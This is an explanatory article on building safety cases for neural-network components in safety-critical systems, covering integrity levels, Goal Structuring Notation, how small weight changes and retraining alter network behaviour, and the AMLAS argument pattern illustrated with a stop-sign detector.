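# Safety Cases for Neural-Network Components in Safety-Critical Systems

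## Safety cases, integrity levels and neural networks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, a new nuclear plant, railway system or defence system needs one before the authorities will approve it, and makers of cars and medical devices have begun to write them too. The practice developed around machinery and ordinary software, which engineers can inspect part by part. A neural network is hard to inspect this way because its behaviour comes from a large table of numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on examples. Even a small change to these numbers may alter the network's behaviour unexpectedly. The numbers change when engineers retrain the network, and they can also change when engineers convert it for new hardware or when memory faults corrupt it.

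### Hazard, risk and integrity

Safety engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which includes injury and damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. A safe system therefore still carries some risk, and someone has to argue that this risk is tolerable.

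The spinning blade in a workshop cutting machine, for example, is a hazard. ISO/IEC rank the remedies in order of priority, with designing the hazard out first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last. The blade has to cut, so the designers enclose it behind a door and fit an interlock, a switch that turns off the motor's power and applies a brake when the door opens.

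A safety requirement states what such a measure has to do and how dependably it has to do it. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* calls the first part the safety function requirement, for example that the blade stops when the door opens. The second part is the safety integrity requirement, which concerns the probability that this function works when needed. An integrity level grades the second part. In the scheme that IEC (2022) describes, safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and the level belongs to a safety function rather than to the whole machine. For functions needed no more than once a year, the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists a SIL 1 failure range of between one in ten and one in a hundred demands. The figures fall by a factor of ten with each further level, to between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at SIL 4. For functions in frequent or continuous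 use, the ranges are given in dangerous failures per hour instead. Cars have a separate scale, ASIL A to D, and aircraft have development assurance levels (DALs) from E up to A.

Failure rates suit relays and brakes much better than they suit design mistakes, because relays and brakes wear out at random and a laboratory can test them by the hundred. A mistake in a specification or a program causes a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC gives the importance of systematic failures as the reason for having SILs. Because it is hard to put a rate on a mistake that nobody has found yet, the integrity level also sets how rigorous development must be, meaning which reviews, tests and analyses the engineers have to carry out. A trained network's wrong answers are also systematic failures, since a network with fixed weights gives the same wrong output whenever it gets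 the same input.

### From nuclear licences to other industries

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. The government introduced a licensing scheme after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first adoption of safety cases to 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* barred everyone except the Atomic Energy Authority from running a reactor on a site without a licence, and required the responsible minister to attach safety conditions to each licence. The duty to write a safety case comes from those conditions, not from the Act itself. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), licence condition 23 now requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 15 requires periodic review.

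Most other industries adopted safety cases after a disaster. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the British rules of 1984, which made chemical manufacturers submit written safety reports, to a European directive that followed the 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The railways did so in 1994, after two serious accidents, though *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) also points to privatisation, which had split one operator into many. Defence procurement followed in 1996, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

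These regimes set goals rather than prescribe a list of measures. Wilkinson contrasts the two approaches using British factory rules of the 1960s. One rule forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with a yes or a no. The other rule read "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and what counted as secure. A safety case extends the second kind of rule to a whole installation. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, argues that the plant meets it. In Britain the goal is usually risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

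A prescriptive list of requirements has merits. Many people credited the power-press rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But somebody has to know what to put on the list, and Habli and colleagues expect prescriptive standards to lag behind the state of the art when a technology moves fast. Neural networks are a clear example of such a technology. A safety case also binds the operator. Under the regimes Wilkinson describes, once the regulator has accepted the case, running the plant in any way that departs from it is an offence.

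There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and concluded that the industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical proof that it worked. Airborne civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate, though its regulators do not require safety cases. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's review of the accident sharply criticised how people wrote and assessed safety cases. He later called the accident a "pure technical failure", in which leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision, and insist that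 a proper case starts with development and lasts until the system retires.

### Drawing the argument

Early safety cases were collections of documents. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the idea of building them around an explicit, structured argument to 1990s research at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard that drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal reasoning. The York work produced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six main elements, and the door interlock can illustrate them all.

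| Element | Shape | In the interlock's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: The operator cannot touch the moving blade. |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | C1: Normal production, excluding cleaning and repair |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A1: The door is the only way to reach the blade. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | S1: Argument over the two ways a moving blade and an open door can coincide |
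| Justification | Oval marked J | J1: Either the blade was moving before the door opened, or it started afterwards. |
| Goal | Rectangle | G2: The blade stops before a hand can reach it through the opening door. |
| Goal | Rectangle | G3: The blade cannot start while the door is open. |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Sn1, under G2: Stopping-time measurements |
| Solution | Circle | Sn2, under G3: Fault tests of the door switch and motor relay |

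Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its evidence. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of" and attach the context, assumption and justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because then a claim could support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where they are attached, so A1 does not need to be repeated under G2.

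The drawing represents the claim that if G2 and G3 are true, G1 is true. SCSC are careful to say that it does not prove this. Readers can use the drawing to challenge the claim, for example by asking whether the door is really the only way in, or whether a thin arm could reach through the chute where the offcuts fall.

The diagram also shows engineers what to repeat when the machine changes. If the maker fits a cheaper brake, for example, the stopping-time measurements no longer describe the machine. G2 then loses its support, and so does G1, which depends on G2, but G3 and its fault tests remain valid. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says authors should keep the case up to date with the system and record the limits of its validity.

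For a vehicle or an aircraft, the context has to include the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as dry motorways in daylight below 100 km/h. Evidence gathered within that ODD supports claims about those conditions but gives little support to claims about driving in snow.

### What a neural network is

Suppose the machine's makers want to replace the door with a camera mounted over the blade and a neural network that detects whether a hand is near the blade.

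The camera delivers a small grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 numbers. The network passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and commonly replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's its weights and b its bias. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the step that replaces negative values, or some other nonlinear step, any stack of layers could represent nothing more complicated than a single weighted sum. The last layer usually omits that step and gives one score for "hand" and one for "no hand", and the higher score determines the network's answer.

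The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This toy network has 100 × 1,025 parameters in its single middle layer of 100 units and 2 × 101 in its last layer, or 102,702 in all. Networks that recognise pedestrians or runways commonly have millions.

Nobody types these numbers in. Training starts from random values and a collection of images that people have labelled "hand" or "no hand". A formula called the loss measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. The training program works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

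new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many batches of images until the loss stops improving or the engineers stop it. They then normally freeze the parameters, and the product runs with those values until someone updates them.

Engineers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fix the network's parameters and the validation set to make choices that training does not, such as how many layers to use and when to stop. (Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that a finished measure reduces the risk.) They keep the test set until the end, to estimate how well the network handles images that were not used to develop it. If they adjust the network after seeing the test results and then test it again on the same images, the test set has become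 a second validation set, and its estimate will tend to overstate the network's performance. The same problem arises when test images are near-copies of training images, such as frames from the same second of video.

### Where code-based assurance stops

When an integrity level requires rigorous software development, much of that rigor involves working on code that people can read.

The first is tracing, in which engineers link each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and each line back to a requirement. For example, "The blade stops when the door opens" leads to a line such as `if door_open: stop_motor()`. The backward link matters as much, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody asked for. In a neural network, engineers can link the requirement to recognise a hand in a dark glove only to all 102,702 parameters as a whole. They also cannot pick out a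 group of parameters that serves no requirement and might cause unwanted behaviour.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. It counts statements, the outcomes of each decision and, at high integrity levels, the separate effect of each condition within a decision. A branch that no test has reached may contain an error or an unwanted function. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single image executes every line and will usually trigger both outcomes of the "replace negatives with zero" step. The tests reach full coverage almost at once, and would do so just as quickly if the table held random numbers instead of trained weights.

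Reviewers also cannot find errors in a neural network's weights the way they can in code. A second engineer can read `if door_open` and notice that it should have been `if not door_closed`, because a broken switch might report neither state, but no reviewer can tell by looking at a weight of 0.0137 that it should be 0.0141.

Programmers divide software into modules with narrow interfaces so that, in a change-impact analysis, they can argue that a change leaves most modules untouched and most of the old evidence still counts. By the same argument, the fault tests still counted after the cutting machine got a cheaper brake. Retraining typically changes nearly every parameter slightly, and in a network like this one each middle unit feeds both final scores. Comparing the old and new files therefore shows that almost everything has changed, but not whether any decision about a real hand has.

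Ordinary code can be fragile too, and one wrong character can keep a blade from stopping, but an engineer can read that character and follow what it does. The old methods remain fully useful for the program that does the network's arithmetic, the camera driver and the brake control, but they don't work for the learned table. In aerospace, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assesses whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need.

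The makers of the cutting machine can still state as a goal in their safety case that the network reports a hand whenever one is near the blade. Their usual evidence will not support that goal, and any other evidence they find will apply only to one particular set of parameter values. They therefore have to work out what they can claim about the network, and how long that claim holds when the parameters change.

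## How small parameter changes alter a network's behaviour

Engineers call a network "robust" or "stable" in at least three senses, and evidence for one may not support another. Parameter sensitivity is how much the outputs change when the parameters change by a given amount and the input stays the same. Input robustness is how well the network keeps its required output when the input changes and the parameters stay the same. Training repeatability is how similar the resulting networks are when engineers repeat the training with small changes to the data, settings or seed. (The seed initialises the random-number generator that picks the starting weights and the order of the training images.) In the cutting machine, parameter sensitivity matters when a fault corrupts a stored weight, input robustness matters when the lamp over the blade flickers, and training repeatability matters when a supplier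 trains the hand detector again for next year's model.

Improving one of these properties can damage another. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained small networks to read handwritten digits. Some also trained on images that an algorithm had altered to fool them, a technique called adversarial training. These networks still read about 91% of the digits under the stronger of two attacks. But when the researchers set a growing share of the weights to zero, as a faulty memory might, these networks lost accuracy earlier than the ordinary ones. With 40% of the weights at zero, their accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over five runs. Dangarikar and Merkel attributed this variation to differences in which weights failed. Five runs of a tiny network can't establish the size of the effect,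 but they give the makers of the cutting machine a reason not to use tests with a flickering lamp as evidence that the network tolerates corrupted weights.

Parameters change by four routes:

- Engineers repeat the training from scratch.
- They update the network on purpose, usually by training the existing one further on new images, and risk negative flips, cases that the old network handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.
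- They convert the trained model into the deployed model, the version that runs on the machine's own processor, often by rounding the weights to 8-bit integers (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning).
- A memory fault corrupts a stored weight while the machine is running.

Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, while a memory fault may change a single weight enormously. An engineer who claims that a network tolerates "small parameter changes" therefore has to say which kind of change the claim covers. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean, warn that even quantisation after training may invalidate properties that engineers established for the original network.

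### A bound on the output change

For a simplified network, a short calculation limits how far the output can move. Leave out the biases and write the network as

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x) …))

Each W is the matrix of weights for one layer, L is the number of layers, and φ is the nonlinear step between layers. The calculation works only if φ turns zero into zero and never increases the distance between two signals. Replacing negative values with zero meets both conditions. The norm of a signal, ‖x‖, is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a layer, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which that layer can lengthen any signal.

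Now change one layer, number k, from W_k to W_k + U.

1. The signal that arrives at layer k has a length of at most ‖x‖ times the norms of all the earlier layers, because each layer lengthens it by no more than its norm and φ never lengthens it.
2. The old and new versions of layer k receive the same signal. Their outputs differ by U times that signal, so by at most ‖U‖ times its length.
3. The later layers are the same in both networks. Each can widen the difference by at most its own norm, and φ cannot widen it.

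Multiplying the three steps together gives

‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖U‖ × (product of the norms of all the other layers)

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same product to bound how fast the output can change with one layer's weights. Biases would cancel out in the third step, but they can increase the signal's norm in the first, so a network with biases needs a larger value in that step.

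If a network has ten layers of norm 2 and an input of norm 1, a change of norm 0.01 in one layer changes the output by at most 1 × 0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12, where 2⁹ is the product of the other nine layers' norms. If the layers had norm 1, the bound would be 0.01. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) calls this type of bound loose because it grows exponentially with the number of layers, whose norms are rarely below 1. The paper also gives the matching bound for input robustness, which multiplies the change in the input by the norms of all the layers. For an input change of 0.01, this bound is 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24. Smaller norms therefore lower both bounds, but a network's actual parameter sensitivity and input robustness can still change in opposite directions within them.

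Whether a shift of 5.12 matters depends on the decision margin, the gap between the two highest scores. The margin shrinks most when the highest score falls and the next highest rises, which can close a gap of up to √2 × 5.12, or about 7.2. If "hand" leads "no hand" by 8, no change of this size in that layer can reverse the answer, but the bound doesn't rule out a reversal if the lead is only 3. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) likewise uses the margin between the top two classes to indicate whether a prediction will stay the same after a change to one layer.

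### Why most changes do little and a few do great harm

The bound assumes that the input lies in the direction the first layer stretches most, that each layer's output lies in the direction the next layer stretches most, and that U is placed to receive the signal at full strength. A layer that doubles a signal in one direction out of a hundred and halves it in the other 99 has a norm of 2, but it shrinks a randomly chosen signal to about 0.54 of its length. Nine such layers, each turned at random relative to the one before, would typically multiply a signal by about 0.004, whereas the bound allows for 512. Training doesn't leave the layers turned at random, because the network has to carry useful features through to the output, so a real network's response will usually lie between these extremes.

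Bounds for random parameter changes can be less pessimistic than bounds for worst-case changes. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) bounds, with high probability, the effect of random parameter noise on the network's behaviour for a given input. The bound depends on the sizes of the signals that the input produces in the lower layers, and not on the product of norms. Because it holds only with high probability, it still allows the rare, much more damaging changes that a safety engineer is looking for.

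In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) measured how rare highly sensitive weights are. They estimated the damage from a fault flipping each weight's sign bit by multiplying the slope of the loss by the distance the weight would jump. In nine image classifiers, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for between 9% and 28% of the total estimated damage. The most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median. They checked the estimate on one network by flipping real bits, one at a time. Flips in a thousand randomly chosen weights caused no measurable change in the loss, while flips in the hundred most sensitive weights raised it by an average of 0.031 each.

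However, a low estimate doesn't prove that a weight is harmless. When Rahaman and Bhunia trained a network only to have smaller slopes on its most sensitive weights, the number of weights that counted as sensitive fell by about two thirds, but actual flips did as much damage as before. The estimate also averages over all kinds of image. In some networks, an attack made one class of image look like another by changing weights whose average sensitivity was modest. In the hand detector, a weight that barely matters over the whole test set might still determine whether the network detects a hand in a dark glove.

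The curvature of the loss partly explains this unevenness. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, note that the loss curves sharply in a few directions and only slightly in many others, so a small change spread at random over the parameters mostly falls in flat directions. Curvature predicts the effects of large changes poorly. In a network of 21,840 parameters trained in the ordinary way, 48% of the parameters were vulnerable to a single-bit error that cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The share was 47% with a training method designed to withstand small changes and 39% with the researchers' own method. These parameters were 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one flipped bit can turn 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵. The 8-bit format that Rahaman and Bhunia used limits the size of such changes, which helps to explain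 why their random flips had so little effect.

### Repeating the training

Training can magnify a tiny difference, especially early on. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from training, copied a network, changed the copy slightly and then trained both identically. Changing one weight at the start was enough to make the two networks reach separate solutions, meaning that blending their final weights gave a network with a higher loss. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced the early divergence but didn't remove it. Image networks pretrained on another task were also generally more stable.

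Recording the random seed is a weak guarantee of getting the same network again. Cima and colleagues point out that hardware that does many floating-point sums in parallel may not be fully deterministic, and that a rounding difference in the first few training steps could be enough to produce a different network.

Two networks with different weights may still give the same answers. The usual measure of disagreement is churn, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because two networks that are both right must agree. Two hand detectors that are each wrong on 1% of images can disagree on at most 2% of them. They might agree on every image, mistakes included, so their accuracy alone does not determine the churn.

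Networks with equal test scores can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which use images altered or collected to probe a particular weakness.

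| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The 50 networks' scores varied more than twenty times as widely on pixelated images as on the ordinary test set, and a network's ordinary score did little to predict its score on corrupted images. If the corrupted images had simply been harder, all 50 networks would have lost about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many distinct networks with near-equal test scores.

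They found the same problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Their evidence on skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy within skin types varied more between networks than overall accuracy did, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they analysed. For the cutting machine, the eye result suggests that two detectors with equal scores may perform differently when the maker switches to another supplier's camera.

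Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between networks in the same group, except for two networks in one group. Yet some patients' diagnoses depended on which network was used. The share of images affected ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group. Larger networks clearly reduced the disagreement only where they were also more accurate. All 50 networks also got some images wrong in the same way, so their agreement did not prove that a diagnosis was correct.

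Overall scores can stay fairly steady across training runs. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an average precision of 51.46 ± 0.82 over five training runs of an object detector for street scenes. A steady score supports a claim about average performance, but gives much less support to a claim that a later version of the detector will find the same pedestrians as the current one.

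The seed can also affect properties that an accuracy test doesn't measure. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ran a verifier on them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to an image's pixels within a set limit can alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images for which the verifier found a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of images with a proof.

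Ten seeds of one small design is a small sample. The verifier also timed out after five minutes, so a missing proof does not mean that the network is fragile. A proof about one network remains valid even if networks trained from other seeds do badly. Le and Cao nevertheless advise against simply picking the seed with the most proofs. On the Mars images, a network's result on one half of the test images only weakly predicted its result on the other half.

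Labelling mistakes are another source of variation. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, searched for a few training labels that would change a given prediction if they were reversed and the network was retrained. They ran the search on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets, and the sets of labels it found were small. Because the search targets influential labels, the results show that a few labels can change a prediction, but they don't measure how often random mistakes would do so. Checking every possible set of mistakes is infeasible, because 10 wrong labels among 10,000 can occur in about 2.7 × 10³³ combinations.

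Training on bad labels also makes a network more sensitive to internal noise. *APEX* (2026) trained image classifiers with growing shares of random labels, then added noise to the signals inside the networks. The more random labels a network had trained on, the less noise it took to lower the probability of its chosen answer to one half.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Sudden jumps alone don't rule out a safety case for a network. One wrong character can also make a safe program dangerous, yet programs can have safety cases. Networks have an advantage here, because their scores vary continuously with their weights and the bound above limits how far the scores can move, while no comparable formula limits the effect of a one-character edit to a program. Only the network's final answer jumps, when one score overtakes another.

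Engineers can usually find what an edit to a program has affected by checking which functions call the altered code and where the program uses the variables that code sets. Functions that share memory or compete for processor time may still affect each other in less obvious ways. A weight in the hand detector's middle layer feeds both scores, so engineers can't work out which hands to test by tracing its connections.

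The effects of a change to the training data are even harder to follow. A compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does when translating it into machine instructions, but training has no such fixed meaning to preserve. Cima and colleagues stress that the whole process shapes the result, from the data to the specialised hardware. Even experts often cannot predict how the choice or order of training data will affect learning, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), and in some cases inspecting the data by eye does not reveal it. If the makers of the cutting machine add 500 photographs of gloved hands and retrain, they have to test the new network to learn whether it still detects bare hands.

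## The structure of the argument for a network component

Engineers need an argument to support the claim that a network reports every hand near a blade. They can start from an argument pattern, a reusable template with blanks to fill in for a particular system. Researchers at the University of York have published a set of patterns for learned components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the manual. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example, a network that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. The figures in the example illustrate how the argument fits together and are not evidence of how well a real detector performs.

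AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and finish training before the product ships. It has six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment | The arguments from the other five stages |
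| 2. Requirements | The allocated safety requirements | The network's own requirements capture their intent, and the network meets them | Expert reviews, simulations |
| 3. Data | The network's requirements | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the network | A report justifying the data requirements; checks of the data against them |
| 4. Learning | The network's requirements, development data, internal test data | The development of the network was sufficient | Development log, internal test results |
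| 5. Verification | The trained network, its requirements, verification data | The network meets each requirement on inputs not used in development | Test results, and proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The trained network, the target platform, descriptions of the system and environment | The component still meets its allocated requirements inside the system | Platform checks, integration tests, plans for monitoring |

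The top claim splits into a development branch and a deployment branch. One reason for the split, according to Hawkins and colleagues, is that some requirements, such as a response within a set time, depend on the hardware, so engineers cannot test them on the network alone. In the development branch, verification results support the claim that the network meets its requirements. The arguments about data and learning attach to the side of that claim and give reasons to trust the data and the network.

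### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. Stage 1 starts with the number of missed signs that would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Suppose the makers tolerate one missed sign per 1,000 miles and expect the car to meet 200 signs over that distance. The detector may then miss at most one sign in 200. The engineers next consider how many frames the camera delivers, how the car's decision software combines them, and how far the car needs to stop. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

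- **SR1:** The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is needed because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 is needed because a sign in the wrong place can appear to apply to the wrong road, for example when a sign on a motorway exit seems to stand on the main carriageway. None of the three requirements mentions neural networks, and all would apply equally to a detector built some other way.

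Habli and colleagues describe the same derivation for a satellite that detects wildfires. From the hazard of a missed fire, they derive a requirement to identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. For the hazard of a false alarm, they set a limit based on an existing service, which averages 52 false alarms a month.

The usual weak point of stage 1 is the hazard list. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system's engineers have identified the right safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer tool whose users found a new hazard only after deployment: the tool recognised the cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

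### Testing the frame requirement

At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so a sign within 80 metres appears in about 57 of them. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing the sign in all 57 would be 0.05⁵⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁵. The car needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, which leaves about 23 frames to detect the sign. The chance of missing it in all 23 would still be about 10⁻³⁰.

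These figures hold only if misses are independent from frame to frame, and they usually aren't. Every frame shows the same sign, so graffiti, an overhanging branch or low sun behind it can cause a miss in all of them. A detector that detects 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also scores 95% per frame, but it misses one sign in 20, ten times the tolerable rate in the example above.

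The wording of SR1 allows this, because "95% of frames" could mean 95% of each sign's frames or 95% of all frames pooled together. A better requirement would count signs, for example by requiring the detector to find at least 199 signs in 200, each in enough frames for the decision software to react before the car is 48 metres away.

SR2 has a similar problem. At 10 frames a second, a rate just under 1% allows nearly 360 false detections an hour. If the errors are independent, the decision software can filter most of them out by waiting for three detections in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 28 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign will look like one in every frame, so this filter won't remove it.

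Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that earlier safety-case patterns gave few details of how to get from a requirement on the car to one on the network. They supplied the missing calculation for one hazard, a car that stops braking because its detector loses sight of a stopped car ahead:

1. At their speed limit of 40 km/h, the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at 10 frames a second.
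2. The tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, gives up on a car only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore needs at least 14 misses.
3. The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames.
4. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With a 99% margin for sampling error, the rates become 6.7% and 11.0%.
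5. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, this gives about one dangerous approach in 10,000.

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of that risk, although they make up at most 4.3% of scenes and the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. Their contribution is high because the sample of crowded frames is small, which makes the margin wide. The engineers should therefore collect more crowded frames before they change the network.

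Like the stop-sign calculation, this one assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it again. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector never saw it, the risk from such cars alone would be ten times the calculated total.

### From the detector to a score

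Stage 2 turns SR1 to SR3 into requirements that engineers can measure on a network. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a common score for detectors. A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each box a confidence score. Engineers compare each box with one that a person drew around the real sign, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

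A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision p over all levels of recall r, counting it as zero at levels that the detector never reaches:

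AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values for all the kinds of object the detector looks for. For stop signs alone, mAP equals average precision.

The network's first requirement, MLR1, is a mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, is that it maintains this score in four levels each of rain and fog, under glare from several angles, in bright and dark surroundings, and for signs that are up to half hidden or have minor or severe damage.

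Meeting MLR1 does not guarantee meeting SR1. A detector that finds only nine in ten signs and produces no false boxes scores exactly 0.90. That score passes MLR1, but the detector's recall is 90% and SR1 requires 95%.

MLR1 does not guarantee SR2 either. Average precision summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one. It also doesn't measure false detections per frame, and if the test images all contain stop signs, it hardly measures how the detector behaves on the long stretches of road without any.

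Position is harder still, because IoU compares areas in an image and SR3 is in metres. Suppose a sign 80 metres away fills 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector draws a 9 by 9 pixel box inside it. The IoU is 0.81, which passes comfortably. But a car that judged distance from the size of the box would place the sign about 89 metres away, an error of 9 metres. Paterson and colleagues recognise the mismatch and call for evidence that any box that fails on IoU also violates SR3. The safety case needs evidence of the converse, that any box with a position error above 1.2 metres fails on IoU, but the box in this example passes.

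The AMLAS manual warns against relying on one measure. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 mph is less dangerous than mistaking it for 70 mph, but an accuracy score counts both errors equally. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements its developers work from. For the stop-sign detector, separate limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors, all measured at the car's confidence threshold, would leave a smaller gap than mAP does. Salay and colleagues take this approach and count only the errors that could cause the hazard in question.

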